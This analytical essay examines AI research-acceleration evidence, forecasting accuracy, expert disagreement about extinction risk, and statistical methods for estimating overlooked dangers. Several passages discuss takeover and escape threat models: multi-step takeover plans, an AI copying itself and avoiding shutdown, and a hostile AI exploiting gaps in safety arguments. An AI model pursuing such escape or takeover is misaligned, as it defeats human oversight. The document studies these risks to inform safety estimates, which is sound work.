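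OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) falls between the two. It says the company's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, and that many of them believe AI is speeding up their research. But it also says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as code output or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Getting more out of each experiment

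Researchers can test whether better thinking can replace experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or expert only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip and last up to 120 hours.

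At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would need roughly 17 to match it.

The model got more out of each hour of experiments by choosing them better. Typing speed can't explain this result, because neither side wrote any code and thinking time didn't count toward the 40 hours. If the result carried over from these small problems to a company's real ones, the company would get 2.3 times as much out of its chips and, by Greenblatt's formula, make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

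Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thought helps. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments when it would otherwise have waited. It began to write down predictions, set conditions for stopping an experiment early and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no gain.

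A planner can skip only so many experiments by predicting their results, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores and even a perfect forecaster would be off by a little. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between simply guessing that each score would equal the previous one and forecasting perfectly.

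Other results from the study are less flattering to the models:

- Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. They have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result than at going beyond it.
- The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
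- When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, this could be chance.

None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' entries combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a published method. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention, so these results don't show that the models can't invent anything.

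The study covers only part of what a planner does, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and made sure a computer could score each answer quickly. Within those limits, it is the most direct evidence so far that a machine can need fewer experiments than good human researchers.

### What a time horizon measures

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

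METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model works for 27 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go, while a person would build it up in stages.

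The measure gives some evidence about planning. METR doesn't count a job as long if it splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A model that finishes such a task has kept track of many steps that depend on each other.

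METR's tasks are mostly in software, and nearly all have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the task, so the models are being compared with capable new hires rather than people who have worked on the project for years. The tasks don't require a model to pick a worthwhile goal, outwit a rival, or wait six months to learn whether a decision was right.

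The number of hours is also less exact than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The next doubling may therefore take more or less improvement than the last one.

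### Small errors in long plans

A 50% success rate would be poor for a plan that can be tried only once. As in the six-step takeover story, the steps' probabilities multiply, so if the planner gets each step right with probability *r*, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*n*. At 99% per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds.

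Checking relaxes this limit a great deal. Suppose that the planner checks every step, notices a share *c* of its mistakes and repeats the step whenever it notices one. A step then goes wrong only if a mistake slips through, and the chance that it ends up right is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*))

| Steps in the plan | No checking | Checks catch 90% of mistakes | Checks catch 99% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
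| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |

Each tenfold improvement in checking allows a plan about ten times as long. This largely explains why AI does so well where tests are easy to run. In one trial, agents had up to 12 hours to improve scientific programs that already worked. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the best agent beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 tasks.

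The table assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that a failed step does no harm, but neither is always true. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. Some steps also can't be retried after they fail. A failed threat, for example, has already alarmed the people who received it.

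### Work with no answer key

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't easily be checked. METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower level.

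Choosing which research to do is closer to planning. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair was better. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models the literature up to 2025 and checked how closely the models' research proposals, more than 90,000 in total, matched papers scientists published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the scientists' but fell far behind in the concrete approaches they suggested.

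The scoring in both studies rewards agreement with human choices, so a model would lose points for a good plan that people would not have thought of, just as it would for a bad one. The studies do show that models don't yet reproduce expert judgment. Reproducing it would be a natural first step toward surpassing it, though perhaps not a necessary one.

Records of everyday work avoid some of this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November. Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

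This is well short of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. His figures imply that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time was only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. For the same models, estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

The gap is probably real, but the 80% standard exaggerates it. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose a quarter of the requests at a company can't succeed, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong or the data doesn't exist. A perfect agent would then complete only 75% of them, even if each took one minute, so it would have no 80% horizon. OpenAI's other figure is more informative under this assumption, since completing 46% of all tasks would mean completing 61%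 of the possible ones. That is still a long way from doing several days of a researcher's work unaided.

### What would show superhuman planning

None of these tests compares an AI system with a first-rate human team over months, on a goal that each side can pursue however it chooses. A convincing test would judge both sides by their results rather than by reviewers' opinions of their plans. Each side might run a real business for a year with the same starting money, in a market where customers and competitors respond to what it does. Some decisions should be hard to reverse, and the human teams should have ordinary AI tools, since they would use them in real competition.

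One success would prove little, because businesses also do well by luck. If ten AI-run businesses each competed against a human-run one, and neither side planned better, the AIs would win at least nine of the ten contests about 1% of the time. Nine wins would therefore be fairly strong evidence of an advantage.

An AI system's win in a business contest would not by itself show that it had better plans. It could win by answering every customer in a second and changing its prices a thousand times a day. To separate planning from speed, the testers could allow both sides the same number of decisions, much as Jaffe and Sherburn allowed everyone the same chip time. If the AI system still won when each side could make only one major decision a week, its decisions would have to be better.

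Testing plans in a simulated business would be cheaper and quicker, but a good plan would fail there if it relied on a customer's or rival's reaction that the simulation's designers had not thought of.

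## Which way estimates about AI have erred

If judging from a short list always made AI look weaker than it is, or always made it look stronger, most forecasts of AI should have erred in that same direction. Researchers have scored many forecasts of what AI would be able to do, but they can't score most forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the evidence about those is much weaker.

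### Progress that came early

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd, a writer, argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030. Critics accused him of falling for company hype, but he now thinks he expected too little progress. In his ranking, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd says anyone who expected what these company heads promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

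In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July.

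The worst errors were about mathematical discovery. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd mostly scored questions he happened to have answered, so his sample isn't random. His measures also overlap, because a single good model can raise a math score, a coding score and its maker's revenue at once. And his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

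### Slow on AI, fast on hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, put a broader set of questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests and in a contest.

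| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be about 1 in 43. Under the same two assumptions, the experts' figures give chances of 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. So the superforecasters did badly, but they may have made one large mistake about the speed of progress rather than four separate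 ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters evidently didn't expect all technologies to progress slowly. They may have overlooked both ways for AI to improve and obstacles to cheap hydrogen, but an explanation that can fit errors in either direction doesn't predict much.

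The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a three-year project that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Its panelists have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the experts expected. The difference in problems solved was small, however. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where the experts expected about two.

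In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

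### Forecasts that were too fast

Other well-known predictions have overestimated how quickly AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so bold ones are probably overrepresented. It also counts predictions as misses whether they come true a year late or never.

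*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to 75% in July. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, so it came closer than most of the slower ones, even though many people had thought it absurdly fast.

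Other groups' forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Earlier, 352 AI scientists had predicted when AI would pass 32 milestones. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

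Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So recent forecasts have been too low mainly on test scores and revenue. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have been more accurate, though some of the boldest were too high.

### Explaining the misses

Todd explains his errors without mentioning overlooked possibilities. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same proportional rise from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%.

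This second mistake can get large quickly. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 10% after another year and a half, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. (It can't double forever, because it can't pass 100%.) In that case, the 10% forecast is too low because it assumes linear growth, not because the forecaster left something off a list.

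LEAP's forecasts in spring 2026 look like the same kind of error. They went from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. METR's main time horizons, for a 50% success rate, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would become about 7.5 hours. The panelists could have come much closer by picking a faster trend, without thinking of any new way for AI to improve.

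Neglect of unlisted possibilities could still explain why they picked the slower one. A trend like this continues only if researchers keep finding improvements, and forecasters usually can't name next year's improvements. If they can't think of any, they may expect a slowdown. Todd's error about mathematics, by contrast, came partly from an obstacle he had thought of. He suspected that having new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, but the gap turned out to be small.

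Forecasters may also choose moderate numbers because they would look foolish if they predicted dramatic change and nothing happened. The heads of AI companies have an incentive to predict dramatic change, because optimism attracts investors. They also see models before anyone else does, which could explain why their estimates, though slightly too optimistic, were more accurate than most people's.

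In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, neither of which used a list of possibilities. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. This result suggests that people should start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason. It doesn't show that thinking about possibilities is useless, because, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

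An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask people to forecast AI's scores on several tests a year ahead, after assigning them at random to different conditions:

- Some would first list ways in which AI might improve. If they were more accurate than people who made no list, overlooked possibilities would be a likely cause of the usual error.
- Some would see past scores on a chart where steady doubling makes a straight line. If this helped more, poor extrapolation would be the likelier cause.
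- Some would forecast anonymously and earn money for accuracy. If they gave higher and more accurate numbers, caution would be a likely cause.

The researchers would also need questions on which people usually overestimate progress, such as how far the cost of hydrogen will fall. Listing ways to make progress might simply raise every forecast of progress. That would look like an improvement for AI, where forecasts have been too low, but would make the hydrogen forecasts worse.

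The tournament's records might provide some evidence sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute says participants wrote more than five million words of argument. Researchers could check whether people who mentioned more routes to progress made better AI forecasts, although a link wouldn't prove that considering more routes helps, because people who know more about AI would probably do both.

### Eightfold disagreement about extinction

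In the tournament, AI experts at first gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. After months of discussion, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by about half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director put little weight on this narrowing.

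Waiting until 2100 won't settle the matter unless the worst happens. If people survive, an event to which the experts gave 97% and the superforecasters 99.62% will have occurred. By Bayes' rule, this would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favor by a factor of

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Waiting a lifetime would therefore provide almost no evidence about which group had the better estimate. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters in this area get feedback slowly and lack good substitutes for the long-run outcome.

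Superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores, but the tournament doesn't support the conclusion that they must also be underestimating the danger. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the scored questions and their worry about the long-run risks were all close to zero. Most of those questions may have had little to do with AI danger, so accuracy on the AI questions alone could be more informative. Even that would be a weak guide, because someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become can still be wrong about what it will do.

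The same problem applies to forecasts made by AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, sooner than almost anyone expected a year ago. He says we still need to learn how well they do on less ordinary questions, and whether humans will go extinct is an extremely unusual one.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. This pattern fits the suggestion, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

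### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute then tried to find out why such people disagree. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant estimated a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic estimated 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

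Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Learning the answer to one of the best test questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap, on average, by 2030.

That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody finds it by 2030, their estimate should fall to *x*, where

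0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

This gives *x* ≈ 0.09%. The skeptics would learn a lot from a positive finding, but they thought one was very unlikely. A negative finding would hardly change their views.

The worried group and the skeptics disagreed mainly about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main influence on the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

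When the worried participants summarized their own case, their first point was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A commenter on the results noticed that the skeptics left this point out when they summarized the same case. The skeptics tended to distrust long chains of reasoning about how AI might cause disaster, and started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

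Each side seems to have broken the other side's outcome into steps. The worried group saw survival as a series of hurdles, so it looked improbable, and the skeptics saw extinction the same way. Listing steps like this could push the two groups' estimates apart. But the study didn't test this, and it included only 22 people, whom the Institute had chosen because they disagreed.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

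How researchers ask about extinction can matter far more than whom they ask. Karger described a survey in which the Institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions as the tournament's participants. The public's median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The Institute then asked the same people again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, it was 1 in 15 million.

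The second survey changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The examples may have made people think the Institute wanted very small numbers. In a follow-up, the Institute removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still offered. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of.

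The original percentages are no more trustworthy, since people who answer in percentages may avoid going far below 1%. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI on a podcast and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually treat tiny chances as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to consider them.

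Comparing a risk with known rare events can also raise people's estimates of it. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure was about 1 in 50,000. This one example doesn't prove that the method works.

Judging by the medians, AI's share of the total risk hardly changed between the two formats, at two fifths in the first survey and half in the second. People seem to have a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats, but little idea of how to turn that into a probability. Surveys may therefore be better at showing which dangers people think are largest than how large they think those dangers are.

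When Rodriguez and Harris recorded the interview in 2024, the Institute had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups had thought about extinction before and were used to probabilities, so the format would probably affect them less. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would cut the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

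The format experiment shows that people's answers depend heavily on which numbers they see, much as Kahneman would expect. It doesn't show whether they underestimate or overestimate the danger, because nobody knows the right answer. The examples also didn't include any specific action an AI might take.

### Testing lists and stories directly

None of these studies compared people who saw a list of ways AI could cause disaster with people who saw only the general question, and none measured their estimates before and after a vivid story. Rosenberg and colleagues leave the effect of different stories to future research. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Karger's recollection that people in the tournament sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

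The claim that short lists distort estimates of AI danger is still an inference from experiments about cars, parking and patients. The inference is reasonable, but the effect could be large, small or different for different people.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by asking three groups for the chance that AI takes over by 2100. The first group would see only the question, the second would also see ten possible routes followed by "or any other route", and the third would see ten obstacles instead. If unpacking works here as it did with the doctors, naming routes should raise estimates and naming obstacles should lower them. Half of each group should answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", since the format might have a bigger effect than the lists.

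To test whether stories change estimates, the researchers could ask people for an estimate, have them read about either a successful or a failed takeover, and ask again. They should ask once more a month later, because a story's effect may fade. A third group should read something unrelated, since people may change their answers just because they are asked twice.

These experiments could show that lists and stories change people's estimates, but not whether the new estimates are more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would need to ask about dangerous events that could happen soon, such as whether an AI agent will break into an outside company's systems during a test in the next year. If people who saw a list of ways this could happen gave better forecasts than people who saw none, those without the list would have been overlooking real danger. If people who saw the list gave worse forecasts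 because their estimates were too high, the list would have led them to exaggerate the danger.

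## Allowing for what nobody has listed

Nobody has tested whether lists make people's estimates of AI danger more accurate, but an estimate can still allow for the possibilities a list leaves out. Risk analysts, statisticians and philosophers have proposed ways to do this, mostly with particle colliders, rare species and scientific theories in mind. Unlike these, a hostile AI might look for gaps in people's reasoning.

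### When a safety argument is wrong

Suppose that engineers study an AI system and conclude that it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the chance of catastrophe if the engineers' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The full chance is

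P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second half of the formula comes to 1 in 100,000. Adding the engineers' 1 in 1,000,000 gives about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times their figure.

| Risk the engineers report | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
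|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |

With these chances of a flaw, the risk can't fall below about 1 in 100,000, however small a number the engineers report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if physicists made a serious mistake in only one argument in a trillion, the chance of such a mistake would almost certainly matter more than the 10^−40.

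Real arguments fail far more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know lives are at stake. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

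A flawed safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real, though. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York, physicists argued that it was safe because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space and the Moon has survived them. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, anyone left to look at the evidence would be on a planet that had survived by luck. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

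Doubt about an argument raises the estimate in these cases only because the stated risk is so low. Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt lowers very high estimates. If an argument concludes that AI is 99% likely to cause human extinction, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 30% chance of extinction if it is, the overall chance of extinction is about 85%.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the first. Physicists expect any tiny black hole made in a collider to evaporate at once. If they are wrong, cosmic rays should also have been making black holes inside certain dense stars, and any that could swallow the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is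 1 in 10,000.

The formula still applies to an AI that searches better than the people judging it, but nobody knows which numbers to use. A mistake in a physicist's safety report does not make a collider more dangerous, but if the engineers overlook a way for a hostile AI to escape, the AI may well find it. The risk if the argument is flawed might then be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, and the total would be about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the engineers' figure.

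The chance of a flaw is also hard to estimate, because records include only the flaws people have found. A journal retracts a paper after somebody notices a mistake. If only a better searcher than us could notice the mistake, the paper stays in print and counts as sound.

### Kinds seen only once

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed from what it has found. I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had used for breaking German codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next find will be of a new kind is roughly

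number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of finds

If testers record 200 successful attacks on an AI system's safeguards, sort them by kind, and find 12 kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 attacks in turn and checking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. Twelve of them would have been new, because each was the only attack of its kind.

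A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds are still missing. If 12 kinds have turned up exactly once and nine exactly twice, there are probably at least 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 kinds that the testers haven't seen. This is a minimum because there could be any number of kinds too rare to appear in a sample of 200.

Marcel Böhme applied these ideas to software in *STADS* (2018). Programmers often test a program by fuzzing it, feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Böhme treats each input like an insect trapped in a biologist's survey. The input's species might be the path it takes through the program's code.

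If the testers have found no errors, the estimate gives them an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. A first error would count as a new species, so it can't be more likely than finding any new species. If testers have run a million inputs and 50 paths have come up exactly once, the chance of an error on the next input is at most about 1 in 20,000. At that limit, a program that handles a million inputs a day could still produce as many as about 50 errors a day.

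The estimate assumes that the next searcher will search in the same way as the last one. For example, a program might crash only when its input starts with a particular sequence of eight bytes. A random input has about 1 chance in 18 billion billion of crashing it, and a tester trying a million inputs a second would need hundreds of thousands of years to have a good chance of finding one that does. Testers using the estimate would correctly conclude that random inputs are very unlikely to crash the program, but someone who read the code could crash it on the first try.

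An AI that searched better than people would be more like the reader of the code. In the earlier example, 6% of attacks by people like the original testers would be of a new kind, but that share could be close to 100% for a searcher that knew which kinds the testers had missed. Counting what experts had found would not have let anyone predict the weakness that an AI model discovered in the signature scheme HAWK.

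The method therefore gives better grounds for alarm than for reassurance. If many kinds have turned up only once, similar searchers will soon find new ones, and a more capable searcher could presumably find those too. If hardly any have, this shows only that more of the same searching would find little new.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have often failed to think of theories that would have fit their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and made his main case for it in his 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered.

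Many of Stanford's examples come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin doesn't seem to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, though nobody needed a new experiment to think of that.

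Sometimes people need new evidence to see what they have left out. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues point out that he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

Stanford's history gives us a reason to distrust conclusions reached by elimination in fields where people have often missed the right answer. "We have ruled out every way the AI could escape" is a conclusion of this kind. We can't learn from the history what is missing or whether it is dangerous. The fact Kelvin missed meant only that the Earth was older than he had calculated. We also can't use the history to work out the probability that something is missing, because nobody has a fair sample of theories to count. Historians write more about theories that were rejected than about dull ones that survived,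 such as the circulation of the blood.

Stanford's critics reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so it should miss fewer ideas. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make today's scientists more cautious about new ideas. The AI results of 2026 suggest that mathematicians, at least, were still missing a lot. They had accepted the 3SUM hypothesis for decades, and refuting it took no new observations.

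Stanford's examples are all ideas that people eventually had. A history written by people can't include ideas that no person could ever have, so if anything it undercounts what an abler mind might think of. Wolpert argues that ideas beyond human reach probably exist, and cites our limited working memory as one sign of how restricted we are. People can hold only about seven separate items in mind at once, while even simple computers can hold far more. But people can get around this limit with notes and diagrams, so it doesn't show that any idea is permanently out of reach.

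### A probability for surprises

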